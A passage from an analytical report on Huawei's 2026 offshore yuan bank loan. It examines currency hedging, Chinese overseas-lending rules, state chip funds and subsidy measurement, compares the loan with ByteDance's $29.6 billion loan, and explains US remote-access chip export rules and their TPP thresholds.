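After seven years of such increases, a dollar would buy about 5.71 yuan. The yuan had recently risen much faster than that, and by October 2026 it was about 5% above the rate in Huawei's 2025 annual report. A company with only dollar income that had borrowed yuan at the earlier rate would have lost more on the currency in that time than it saved in interest. The yuan could just as well fall over the next seven years, in which case the same company would gain on the currency as well as save on interest.

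Spending in dollars creates a different risk. If Huawei kept the loan in yuan for a year before buying foreign memory chips in dollars, a fall in the yuan would reduce the number it could buy. After the purchase, the loan would carry no further currency risk if Huawei repaid the banks from sales in China, whatever it had bought with the money.

A company can remove the exchange-rate risk with a hedge, such as a contract to buy yuan on a future date at a price fixed today. The bank that sells this contract can protect itself by buying the yuan now and holding them until that date. While it holds them, it earns the low yuan interest rate instead of the higher dollar rate. It passes that loss on to the customer, so the hedge costs roughly the difference between the two rates.

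Hedging against currency risk would have removed most of Tencent's saving from borrowing in yuan. Its ten-year yuan rate was 2.40%, and US government rates were 3.0 to 3.6 points higher than Chinese ones. With a hedge, borrowing yuan would therefore have cost Tencent about 5.4% to 6.0% in dollars, compared with 6.10% for borrowing dollars directly. This reduces the saving from 3.7 points to between 0.1 and 0.7. The exact figure depends on rates in the currency markets, which differ slightly from government bond rates, and the bank's fee would reduce the saving further.

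Liu Ying, a researcher at Renmin University, told 中国证券报 that policy for the offshore yuan market should aim to cut foreign institutions' hedging and compliance costs, not just increase the supply of bonds.

Chinese technology companies can often borrow yuan without a hedge. They pay for most of their investment in China in yuan, so yuan bonds match their spending, as Zuo Yiming of the rating agency CSCI Pengyuan said in an article that 证券时报 republished from 21世纪经济报道. They also earn yuan at home. Huawei similarly earns most of its revenue in China, and the interest on the new loan is very small compared with that revenue. The loan therefore probably does save Huawei money compared with a dollar loan.

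Huawei could also have borrowed yuan in mainland China, where it regularly sells short-term paper and medium-term notes. Borrowing offshore instead probably saves nothing. Ming Ming, chief economist at the broker CITIC Securities, said that offshore yuan bonds generally pay investors somewhat more than similar mainland bonds, so borrowers pay more too. On 15 billion yuan, an extra 0.2 percentage points of interest would cost 30 million yuan a year. Low yuan rates are a good reason to borrow yuan instead of dollars, but they don't explain why Huawei borrowed offshore.

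### The April 2026 notice on overseas lending

In April 2026, six months before the loan, China's central bank and its foreign-exchange regulator issued a notice that relaxed the rules on mainland banks' lending to companies abroad. This change might seem to be a reason for the loan. *政策支持叠加企业出海需求 银行境外贷款业务加速扩容* (郝 and 杨, 2026) describes the main changes.

Each mainland bank has a limit on its outstanding overseas loans. The limit is its core capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, times a multiplier for its type of bank and an adjustment factor that regulators can change. The notice raised the multiplier for foreign-owned banks in mainland China from 0.5 to 1.5. With an adjustment factor of one, such a bank with 10 billion yuan of core capital could lend 15 billion abroad instead of 5 billion. The multiplier for the Export-Import Bank of China, a state policy bank, rose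 from 3 to 3.5. The minimum limit, which helps small banks, rose from 2 billion yuan to 10 billion, so a bank may now lend up to 10 billion even if the formula gives less.

The limits did not go up for large state-owned commercial banks such as ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank. The higher minimum could have helped one of the three unnamed lenders if that lender was small, because an equal share of Huawei's loan would be 2.5 billion yuan, more than the old minimum. But a bank that small would be taking a big risk on one customer, so larger lenders are more likely.

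The other main change applies to every mainland bank and concerns indirect loans, in which the bank supplies money to an overseas bank that then lends to the customer. For indirect loans of more than a year, the overseas bank may now follow the rules of its own country or territory, which in effect removes the Chinese registration requirement. Huawei's lenders could have used this route to send yuan from their mainland head offices through Hong Kong.

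It is not known whether they did. The notice covers loans to companies outside the mainland, so it would matter only if the borrower was one of Huawei's offshore subsidiaries. 观察者网 named the borrower as the main operating company in Shenzhen. The banks' Hong Kong arms may also have had enough yuan of their own. The part of the notice that helped foreign-owned banks most was of little use to Huawei, because fear of US law, not a Chinese limit on lending, had kept those banks away.

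Chinese banks had a commercial reason to lend abroad regardless of the notice. Ni Jun, a banking analyst at GF Securities, expects overseas business to offset some of the pressure on their profit margins at home. Financial institutions in Shanghai had 657 billion yuan of overseas yuan loans outstanding at the end of June 2026, 14% more than at the start of the year. The notice was in force for less than half of that period, so it can't be the only cause of the growth.

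## State money: the national chip fund and the question of subsidy

Huawei's three named lenders, Bank of China, China Construction Bank and ICBC, each pledged 21.5 billion yuan to China's national chip fund in 2024, more than Huawei's entire 15 billion yuan loan. The state controls these banks and openly uses them to build up the chip industry, so their loan to Huawei could also be state support. That depends mainly on whether Huawei's interest rate is lower than a commercial lender would have charged.

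### The Big Fund

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, started in 2014 with 139 billion yuan, according to Lee's *China's Big Fund 3.0*. A second phase followed in 2019 with 204.1 billion. The third was registered on 24 May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) and 19 shareholders, according to TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). It is about as large as the first two phases combined.

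| Shareholder in phase III | Pledge, billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 60 | 17.4% |
| China Development Bank Capital | 36 | 10.5% |
| ICBC | 21.5 | 6.3% |
| Agricultural Bank of China | 21.5 | 6.3% |
| Bank of China | 21.5 | 6.3% |
| China Construction Bank | 21.5 | 6.3% |
| Bank of Communications | 20 | 5.8% |
| Postal Savings Bank of China | 8 | 2.3% |
| Eleven others | 134 | 39.0% |

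The individual bank pledges, except for Postal Savings Bank's, come from Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure*. The newspaper lists 21.5 billion yuan for that bank too, which would bring the six banks' total to 127.5 billion. MNI puts the total at 114 billion, which leaves 8 billion for Postal Savings Bank.

These sums are promises. The six banks announced that they intended to invest (China Daily, 2024). *China sets up third fund with $47.5B to boost chip industry*, a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, calls the finance ministry's 60 billion yuan "paid-in capital". But 60 billion is the ministry's entire share, and the fund was only a few days old when the story ran, so this money had probably only been promised too.

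Phase III can buy shares in chip companies directly or through private equity and venture capital funds it manages. It aims to clear critical bottlenecks in the industry, according to Caixin Global's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into Big Fund III to Boost Chip Development* (2024). Lee sees the first phase as a step from plain state support towards a more market-driven approach, because it attracted money from state-owned companies and financial institutions. Shareholders who can lose money have a reason to choose carefully, but most of the known shareholders in phase III are themselves arms of the state, and the earlier phases didn't always choose well. Fortune mentions notable failures and corruption scandals in China's earlier chip drives, and Caixin Global reports that investigators looked into former executives of the fund.

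The Big Fund's most visible deal of 2026 involved SMIC, Huawei's domestic foundry. In June the fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder after a record buyout on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, according to *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026). The fund's phases are separate companies, so the stake may belong to a phase earlier than Phase III. A buyout transfers existing shares between owners, so it doesn't by itself give a foundry money for new factories. Phase III's purchases are harder to trace, partly because it can invest through other funds.

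The Big Fund had not bought into Huawei's main chip design companies by the end of 2025, when Huawei still owned 100% of the two HiSilicon subsidiaries that it reports as developing and selling chips. Huawei has sold stakes in subsidiaries before. In 2024 it agreed to sell 10% of its car-technology subsidiary to each of two outside companies. So the state could probably buy a stake in Huawei's chip business if both sides wanted it, even though the rules make it difficult to list the whole group on a stock exchange.

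Local governments and state companies also run smaller chip funds. Shanghai's third chip fund raised its registered capital from 0.5 billion to 6 billion yuan, according to DQI's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*. A fund tied to the city's state-owned capital is due to contribute 4.5 billion of the increase. In July 2026, China Life, a state-owned insurer, was planning a chip fund of $737 million, or about 5 billion yuan, according to *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026). Together these two funds would be about 3% the size of the national fund's phase III.

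### Grants, shares and loans

If a chip company receives 15 billion yuan from the state as a grant, it keeps all of the money, usually on conditions such as carrying out a research project. If the state instead buys 15 billion yuan of new shares, the company doesn't have to repay the money either, but the state owns part of the company and is entitled to part of its future profits.

If the money is a loan, the company must repay it with interest, and the only subsidy is any discount on the interest rate. A discount of one percentage point on 15 billion yuan would save the company 150 million yuan in the first year. Over seven years, it would save 1.05 billion yuan if the company repays the principal at the end, or 600 million if it repays in seven equal yearly installments. A grant of 15 billion yuan would be worth about 14 times the larger saving.

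A state fund can also subsidize a company by buying its shares and accepting a lower return than a private investor would want for the same risk. Once phase III has invested all its money, each percentage point of return that its shareholders forgo will be worth 3.44 billion yuan a year to the companies it invests in. Huawei would get none of this directly, though it might benefit if the fund helped SMIC expand.

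### How economists measure a cheap loan

A loan from a state bank is not automatically a subsidy. Economists compare its interest rate with a benchmark, the rate a commercial lender would charge the same borrower for a similar loan:

yearly subsidy = (benchmark rate − rate paid) × debt outstanding.

The benchmark is usually the rate a very safe borrower pays, plus a premium for the risk that this particular borrower will default. The safe rate is public, but the premium is a matter of judgement, and any error in it leads to an error in the estimated subsidy.

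World Trade Organization rules use much the same comparison. A government loan confers a benefit only if the borrower pays less than it would on a comparable commercial loan that it could actually get. The rules also require the lender to be a government or a "public body", and countries have argued for years over when a state-owned commercial bank counts as one.

Much of the research comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. Governments rarely publish the details of individual loans, so its economists work from the accounts of the companies that receive support, according to a summary of the OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets*. This lets them include support through state banks and state investment funds. It also makes the average cost of a company's debt easier to measure than the price of a single loan.

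The OECD's 2019 report *Measuring distortions in international markets* found that the 21 large chip companies it studied had received more than $50 billion of government support from 2014 to 2018. Cheap loans and cheap equity made up an especially large part of this support and were concentrated in one jurisdiction, while all 21 companies received support for research and investment. TechNode (2019) reported that Chinese companies received 86% of the cheap equity, partly through the Big Fund. The equity figure is uncertain because, as Nielson (2022) noted when presenting the work for the OECD, cheap equity is hard to measure. Nielson used the middle one of several estimates.

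In 2021 the OECD extended the work to 306 manufacturers in 13 sectors, again under the title *Measuring distortions in international markets*. Cheap loans mattered most in heavy industry, while cheap equity was more common in high-tech sectors such as chips and aerospace. Companies that were more than 25% state-owned also seemed to benefit more from cheap loans. These findings are a reason not to assume that Huawei's loan is cheap, because the company makes technology products and says its employees own it. But if Huawei is effectively state-owned, as Balding and Clarke argue, the ownership finding is a reason to suspect that the loan is cheap.

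The newest figures point more towards cheap loans. In June, the OECD (2026) reported that manufacturers based in China get relatively more support than competitors elsewhere, mainly as grants and below-market loans. It found that subsidies across 15 industries worldwide came to $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of company revenue. Over the two decades to 2024, Chinese companies received three to eight times as much as companies in OECD countries, depending on the region. Subsidies in China's chip sector had reached nearly 10% of revenue, according to Corlin (2026).

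China's commerce ministry objected that the OECD's definition of a subsidy departs from the consensus at the World Trade Organization, and that the OECD report overlooks Chinese companies' efficiency and scale, the South China Morning Post reported. The OECD's broad definition covers direct subsidies, tax breaks and favourable loans, including some loans at rates below the banks' own base lending rates, according to HKFP's *Huge state subsidies give China unfair edge over foreign rivals, OECD says*. The ministry's point about efficiency and scale has little bearing on whether a particular loan is cheap, because a very efficient company can still borrow below the market rate.

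### The test applied to Huawei's loan

Huawei's rate is unknown, so the test can only show how large the discount would be at different rates. The table uses a benchmark of 2.74%, the seven-year rate estimated from Meituan's offshore yuan bonds of October 2026. The last two columns compare the discount with the government grants Huawei received in 2023 (7,327 million yuan) and 2025 (3,900 million yuan).

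| Huawei's rate | Discount, percentage points | Worth per year, million yuan | Share of 2023 grants | Share of 2025 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.74% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.24% | 0.50 | 75 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 1.74% | 1.00 | 150 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 1.57% | 1.17 | 176 | 2.4% | 4.5% |

The last row shows roughly how large a discount could be. In April 2026 China's Ministry of Finance (2026) offered investors in Hong Kong an additional amount of an existing yuan bond, due in 2031, that paid 1.57%. If the banks had lent to Huawei at that rate, they could have earned as much by lending to the Chinese government, without the risk of Huawei defaulting. A bank would have little reason to accept this except political pressure. So unless the benchmark is much too low, the subsidy is unlikely to exceed about 180 million yuan a year.

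The benchmark could be too low if an independent lender would have considered Huawei a greater risk than Meituan. At a benchmark of 4%, a loan at 2.74% would contain a subsidy of 189 million yuan a year. But the absence of foreign banks does not by itself justify a higher benchmark, since they were mainly worried about US law. A better comparison is the rate that a profit-seeking bank with no business in the United States would charge.

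Huawei's other debts provide a second benchmark. At the end of 2025 it had 201.2 billion yuan of unsecured yuan bank loans at floating rates between 2.10% and 2.75%. If the new loan's rate is in the same range, its first-year interest would be 315 to 413 million yuan. The 2.74% estimate is near the top of that range of rates. This could mean that Chinese banks undercharge Huawei, or it could reflect the fact that Meituan's rate is fixed, since a floating rate can fairly start lower because it can rise later.

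Huawei's yuan bonds allow a comparison that doesn't depend on Meituan. In 2024 Huawei sold 1 billion yuan of notes due in 2034 at a fixed 2.48%. Its floating-rate long-term loans cost an average of 2.32% at the end of that year, according to Huawei's *2024 Annual Report*. The gap is only 0.16 percentage points, and investors normally want a higher rate when they fix it for ten years. On this evidence, Huawei's banks were charging close to the market rate, although state banks may also have bought the notes, which would weaken the comparison.

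All of these rates are below China's loan prime rate of 3.50% for long loans. Good Chinese borrowers could also borrow for less than that on the open market, where Tencent paid 2.40% for ten years, so a rate below the prime rate is not in itself evidence of a favour.

If Huawei is borrowing at below-market rates, its older loans matter far more than the new 15 billion yuan loan, which adds only about 7% to its debt of 201.2 billion yuan. A discount of half a percentage point on that existing debt would be worth about 1 billion yuan a year. A full point would be worth about 2 billion, more than half of Huawei's government grants for 2025.

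### Grants in Huawei's accounts

Huawei's accounts confirm the figure of 7.3 billion yuan in grants for 2023, and show that the amount has fallen since.

| Year | Government grants, million yuan | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,327 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 5,717 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 3,900 | 0.4% |

Most of these grants came with conditions, generally tied to research projects. The figures differ somewhat from the cash Huawei received each year, because it spreads grants for buildings and machines over the years it uses them and defers grants for future expenses until it incurs those expenses. The figures could therefore still exclude part of a large grant received in 2025.

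The 2025 figure equals about 2% of what Huawei spent on research that year. Even if Huawei got one percentage point off the interest on all its yuan bank loans, its grants and interest savings would total about 5.9 billion yuan, or 0.7% of revenue. That is far below the nearly 10% of revenue that Corlin reports for Chinese chip companies. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Huawei sells many products besides chips and the 5.9 billion yuan leaves out tax breaks.

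Some support may also reach Huawei through its suppliers. State companies can subsidise others by selling them goods below the market price, according to the OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024). If SMIC sold Huawei cheap wafers, the benefit would show up as lower production costs rather than as a grant. There is no sign of this in the reports on the loan, and SMIC has good commercial reasons to charge full price while foundry capacity is short.

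### Industrial policy or ordinary lending

There is a reasonable case that the loan is a form of industrial policy. Its three named lenders are state-owned and have pledged 64.5 billion yuan to a fund whose sole purpose is to strengthen Chinese chipmaking. Their seven-year loan went to a company at the centre of that effort, when its spending on chips was rising and foreign banks were absent. The OECD also found that cheap bank loans are one of the two main forms of support that Chinese manufacturers receive.

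This argument does not depend on a low interest rate. Officials might want banks to lend more to chip companies at normal rates, and a bank might then approve a loan to Huawei that it would otherwise have refused. The usual measure would put the subsidy at zero, even though policy had changed who got the money. But this kind of help is only valuable to a company that would struggle to borrow elsewhere, and Huawei can sell bonds in mainland China.

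The argument that the loan is ordinary lending rests first on Huawei's accounts. *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’* (Zhang, 2026) reported that net profit rose by 8.7% in 2025. The company also had more cash and short-term investments than debt, although its first half of 2026 was poor. Huawei also appears to care about the interest rates it pays. At the end of 2023 it owed the equivalent of 37.7 billion yuan in Hong Kong dollar loans at 6.00% to 6.94%, and a year later it had none.

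Research by CF40, a Chinese think tank, supports a more general version of this view. In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Zhu and Guo (2026) examined more than 5,300 companies listed in mainland China. They argue that the country's newer industries increasingly grow on their own cash flow, equity and profits instead of cheap credit. Huawei is unlisted, so it is not in their sample, but its operations also brought in plenty of cash in 2025. The paper describes a trend across many companies and, like the OECD's averages, can't show what the six banks charged Huawei.

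So far the evidence suggests that this is ordinary lending. The banks' holdings in the Big Fund show that they carry out state policy, but in that case they bought shares and announced it. Huawei's existing loans are priced close to its bonds, so there is no particular reason to expect a large discount on the new one.

The interest rate would be the best evidence of whether the loan is subsidised. A rate below about 1.6% would strongly suggest a subsidy, unless yuan rates in general had fallen sharply, while anything from 2.10% to 2.75% would match what Huawei already pays. It would also help to know what the multinational banks offered, if anything, and whether any of the three unnamed lenders is privately controlled. If a private bank accepted the same terms, political pressure would be a less likely explanation. An official instruction to lend, or cheap central bank funding tied to the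 loan, would suggest state support.

Huawei's 2026 annual report may provide part of the answer, because the company publishes the lowest and highest rates on its yuan bank loans each year. If the lowest rate drops well below 2.10% without a similar fall in market rates, the new loan will be a likely reason.

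## ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan of September 2026

About six weeks before Bloomberg reported Huawei's loan, the three lenders it named joined a loan about thirteen times as large to ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Like Huawei, ByteDance is an unlisted Chinese technology company that spends heavily on AI, but 13 of its 28 lenders were foreign banks. Its loan therefore helps show whether foreign banks are avoiding all such companies or only Huawei.

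### From $20 billion to $29.6 billion

In June 2026 ByteDance was in early talks with banks about borrowing roughly $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026). The loan would add to its debt instead of replacing older loans. The proposed term was three years, which ByteDance could extend to up to five.

By early September the banks had offered more than $30 billion, and ByteDance raised the loan to $29.6 billion, as 龙 reported in *报道：字节跳动获得近300亿美元贷款 规模为亚洲今年以来第二大*. It took nearly everything on offer, though it could have kept to $20 billion and pressed the banks for a lower price. Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, coordinated the loan, and the lenders signed it in the second week of September.

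Most of these details come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as with Huawei's loan. Unlike Huawei's loan, ByteDance's has a second source. A person close to ByteDance confirmed the amount to the Chinese business publication Caixin, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026).

Only the Japanese investment group SoftBank had raised a larger dollar loan in Asia in 2026. In March it borrowed $40 billion to fund its stake in OpenAI, using a bridge loan, which a company repays once it has arranged longer-term finance. Lending in Asia was otherwise slow, and 龙 cites Bloomberg's finding that the first half of 2026 was the weakest in 16 years. With few other large borrowers, banks had a reason to compete to lend to ByteDance.

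### The price and the security

ByteDance pays 68 basis points over SOFR, the dollar benchmark rate, down from 85 on its previous offshore loan. On $29.6 billion, the 17-point difference saves about $50 million a year. The new margin is the initial one and changes if ByteDance extends the loan, according to 金融界's *字节跳动据报获近300亿美元贷款 为亚洲今年第二大* (2026), which doesn't give the size of the change.

ByteDance's margin of 68 basis points is among the lowest any Chinese technology company has paid on a comparable loan. The African Export-Import Bank planned to pay 125 basis points over the same benchmark for three years. On the assumptions used earlier for Huawei's five-year loan of 2019, ByteDance's margin covers a default risk of about 1.1% a year. Huawei's price covered roughly twice that risk, but it also included upfront fees.

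The loan is probably unsecured, meaning that the banks have no claim on particular assets if ByteDance fails to pay. None of the reports mentions pledged assets. The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* calls the revenue of TikTok and Douyin "the collateral" when explaining why banks trust ByteDance to repay, but it doesn't describe any legal claim on that revenue.

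### The 28 lenders

Fifteen Chinese banks supplied $18.9 billion, or 64% of the loan. The table combines the figures in 信報 with those in 香港商報's *字節跳動傳獲28家銀行逾2300億貸款* (2026). The amounts for the unnamed banks in the fourth and last rows are each total minus the amounts for the named banks.

| Lender | Billion dollars | Share of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| ICBC | 3.0 | 10.1% |
| Bank of China | 2.5 | 8.4% |
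| China Construction Bank | 1.5 | 5.1% |
| Twelve other Chinese banks | 11.9 | 40.2% |
| HSBC | 1.5 | 5.1% |
| Two other foreign banks, $1.5 billion each | 3.0 | 10.1% |
| Ten other foreign banks | 6.2 | 20.9% |

ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank together lent ByteDance $7 billion, about three times the size of Huawei's loan. Some of the 28 banks took part through branches or subsidiaries, so some of the Chinese banks' money may have come from their offices in Hong Kong or abroad.

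Foreign banks supplied $10.7 billion of the loan, almost exactly what ByteDance borrowed in 2024 from about 20 Chinese and international banks, but about half of what it asked for in June 2026. So ByteDance got most of its money from Chinese banks even though foreign banks were glad to lend to it. Huawei's reliance on Chinese banks is therefore less unusual than the absence of any foreign bank from its loan.

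### What ByteDance wants the money for

The loan is stated to be for general corporate purposes, the same phrase as in the reports on Huawei's loan. Caixin Global says it will fund ByteDance's AI ambitions. ByteDance's planned spending on them is less clear, because published figures for its 2026 capital spending range from 160 billion yuan to about three times as much.

| Date of report | Planned capital spending for 2026 | Status |
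|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 160 billion yuan ($22.7 billion) | Preliminary plan |
| 9 May 2026 | More than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Raised plan |
| 27 May 2026 | Up to $70 billion (about 466 billion yuan) | Under discussion |

The first figure comes from the Financial Times. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025) reported that about half of the 160 billion yuan was for AI chips. That is about as much as Huawei expected to earn from all its AI chips in 2026. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported the second figure and gave higher memory chip prices as one reason for the increase. The third figure comes from Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026).

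The 160 billion yuan plan was out of date by the time of the loan. The two May figures are harder to reconcile, since ByteDance is unlikely to have more than doubled its budget in 18 days. Managers were discussing $70 billion as an upper limit, while the 200 billion yuan was a plan. The two figures may also differ in what they cover, such as data centres abroad. In November, people familiar with ByteDance still described a plan to invest up to $70 billion as central to its AI strategy, according to 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026). The report doesn't give a period for the spending.

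The size of the loan is some evidence for the higher figure. Bloomberg's sources said in May that much of the $70 billion would come from ByteDance's 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. That would have left a gap of about $20 billion, the amount ByteDance asked banks for a month later.

ByteDance's profit then fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $120 billion, according to figures from The Information in TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). At that pace, a full year's profit plus the enlarged loan would again total about $70 billion. With a budget of $30 billion, ByteDance could have managed without the loan.

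But the sums could match by chance. Profit is only a rough guide to the cash a company can invest, and ByteDance may have spent some of its profit on other things. When loans are cheap, companies also borrow before they need the money, as Huawei may have done.

If ByteDance does spend anything like $70 billion in a year, few other Chinese companies will spend nearly as much. The research firm Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend a combined $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). Logan Wright, a partner at Rhodium, thinks a lack of finance will probably hold back Chinese AI more than a lack of chips in the long run. ByteDance borrowed easily in September, but its AI spending draws on the profits of very large advertising and shopping businesses, which a company like DeepSeek doesn't have.

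A large part of the spending is outside China. ByteDance has a $25 billion project in Thailand and is adding a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. In November it was also considering a second phase of its data centre in north-eastern Brazil, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). Dollars are more useful than yuan for such projects, and TikTok's foreign sales give ByteDance foreign currency to repay dollar debt.

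Some of the money may reach Huawei, ByteDance's largest domestic supplier of AI chips. ByteDance is moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). Foreign banks that won't lend to Huawei may therefore be helping one of its biggest customers pay for Ascend chips.

### The two loans side by side

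| | ByteDance | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed in September 2026 | Reported in October 2026 |
| Size | $29.6 billion (198.7 billion yuan) | 15 billion yuan (about $2.26 billion) |
| Currency | US dollars | Offshore yuan |
| Tenor | 3 years, extendable to 5 | 7 years |
| Price | 68 basis points over SOFR at first | Not public |
| Lenders | 15 Chinese and 13 foreign banks | 6 Chinese banks |
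| Reported purpose | General corporate purposes, AI | General corporate purposes, AI chips |
| Standing under US law | Not known to be on the Entity List | On the Entity List since 2019, and on trial in New York when Bloomberg reported the loan |

The yuan value of ByteDance's loan is from 财新网's *字节跳动获得296亿美元贷款* (2026).

US export controls limit which Nvidia chips companies in China, including ByteDance, can buy. But in December 2025 ByteDance was expected to buy 20,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips if the sales were approved, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*. Huawei could hardly have planned such a purchase because it is on the Entity List.

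ByteDance has also had serious political trouble in the United States. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required it to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned there. Later that year, ByteDance asked banks for $9.5 billion, with Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan coordinating the loan, according to Reuters' *ByteDance taps banks for $9.5 billion Asia dollar corporate loan, sources say* (2024). It ended up with $10.8 billion. Hostility in Washington evidently did not deter American banks. Lending to Huawei was a harder decision for a bank because Huawei faced criminal charges.

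### What the contrast can and cannot show

The two companies' loans of 2019 make a fairer comparison than those of 2026, because they were almost the same size. In April 2019 ByteDance borrowed $1.3 billion from banks that included Bank of America, Citigroup, HSBC and JPMorgan, according to The Star's *TikTok owner gets a US$1.3bil loan from Wall Street* (2019). The newspaper called this rare for a start-up, since banks in Asia's loan market usually preferred mature companies. Three months later Huawei, which was mature and profitable, borrowed $1.49 billion only from Chinese banks. Citigroup and HSBC had underwritten a loan to Huawei in 2013, so they had no general objection to lending to it.

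Huawei's legal troubles in the United States can therefore explain why the foreign banks stayed away from it in 2019, while size, maturity and Chinese ownership can't. The 2026 loans fit this explanation, since foreign banks lent ByteDance nearly five times the total of Huawei's loan.

They fit other explanations as well. Huawei may have disliked the terms that multinational banks offered, if they offered any. It also wanted yuan, which Chinese banks can supply more easily than most foreign ones, while ByteDance wanted dollars. Huawei earns most of its revenue in China, so it might have chosen a yuan loan from Chinese banks even if foreign banks had been willing to lend to it.

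The difference in tenor is just as hard to interpret. The Chinese banks may have lent to Huawei for seven years because they trusted it for longer than ByteDance's lenders trusted ByteDance. But Huawei may have paid extra for the additional years, as it did in 2019, and ByteDance may have wanted only a short loan.

Public disclosure doesn't explain the difference in lenders, because Huawei publishes audited accounts and ByteDance doesn't. Banks rely instead on information they get in confidence, and outsiders can't compare what the two companies showed their lenders.

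ByteDance is also bigger and much more profitable, with about 1.7 times Huawei's revenue and 5.6 times its net profit in the first half of 2026. Scaling Huawei's 15 billion yuan loan by revenue would give ByteDance a loan of about 26 billion yuan, and scaling it by profit would give about 84 billion. ByteDance borrowed 198.7 billion, far more than Huawei relative to either revenue or profit.

Huawei most likely borrowed only 15 billion yuan because that was roughly what it wanted, not because it lacked foreign lenders. Chinese banks alone lent ByteDance more than eight times as much. They may have been more reluctant to lend to Huawei, which already owed banks about 200 billion yuan, but an extra 15 billion would hardly have brought them to their limit.

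## How US chip rules reach lenders: the data-centre loans delayed in November 2026

Four weeks after Bloomberg reported Huawei's loan, a new US rule on AI chips made banks hesitate over billions of dollars in loans to data centres in Southeast Asia. The rule came too late to affect Huawei's loan, and it mainly concerns American chips, but it shows how an export control can delay a loan without banning lending. Financing Huawei's own chips carries a different legal risk, which dates from 2025.

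### What the November rule requires

Before the rule, a Chinese company needed a US licence to buy Nvidia's best chips but could rent them from a data centre abroad. The US Commerce Department's export office had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese technology companies therefore rented a lot of computing power in Southeast Asia.

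The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

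It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau thinks chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier reports the sales.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". The government had seemed more relaxed on 31 May, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that genuine data-centre operators who followed the rules could keep using chips they had already installed.

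The rule does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to run TikTok's recommendations, but not to train a large language model. A bank lending to the company that rents out the chips would need to know which of these ByteDance was using them for, and ByteDance could change that use after the loan was made.

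### How many chips reach the threshold

A data centre needs a licence once it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. The bureau adopted this measure for AI chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

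TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

Multiplying by the bit length helps in comparing different kinds of chip, because calculations on shorter numbers are easier. If a chip can work in several formats, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia's B300 does 15,000 trillion operations per second in the four-bit format FP4, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of the individual chips' TPPs, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

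The table applies this to the chip speeds given earlier. It includes Huawei's Ascend 950DT only for comparison.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2,000 × 8 | 16,000 | 750 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 50,000 × 4 | 200,000 | 60 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2,000 × 4 | 8,000 | 1,500 |

This threshold is low for a commercial data centre. Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so three racks exceed it. A small Chinese company could still rent a few dozen chips without a licence, but any project that needs a loan of several hundred million dollars will be far above the threshold if its main customer is Chinese.

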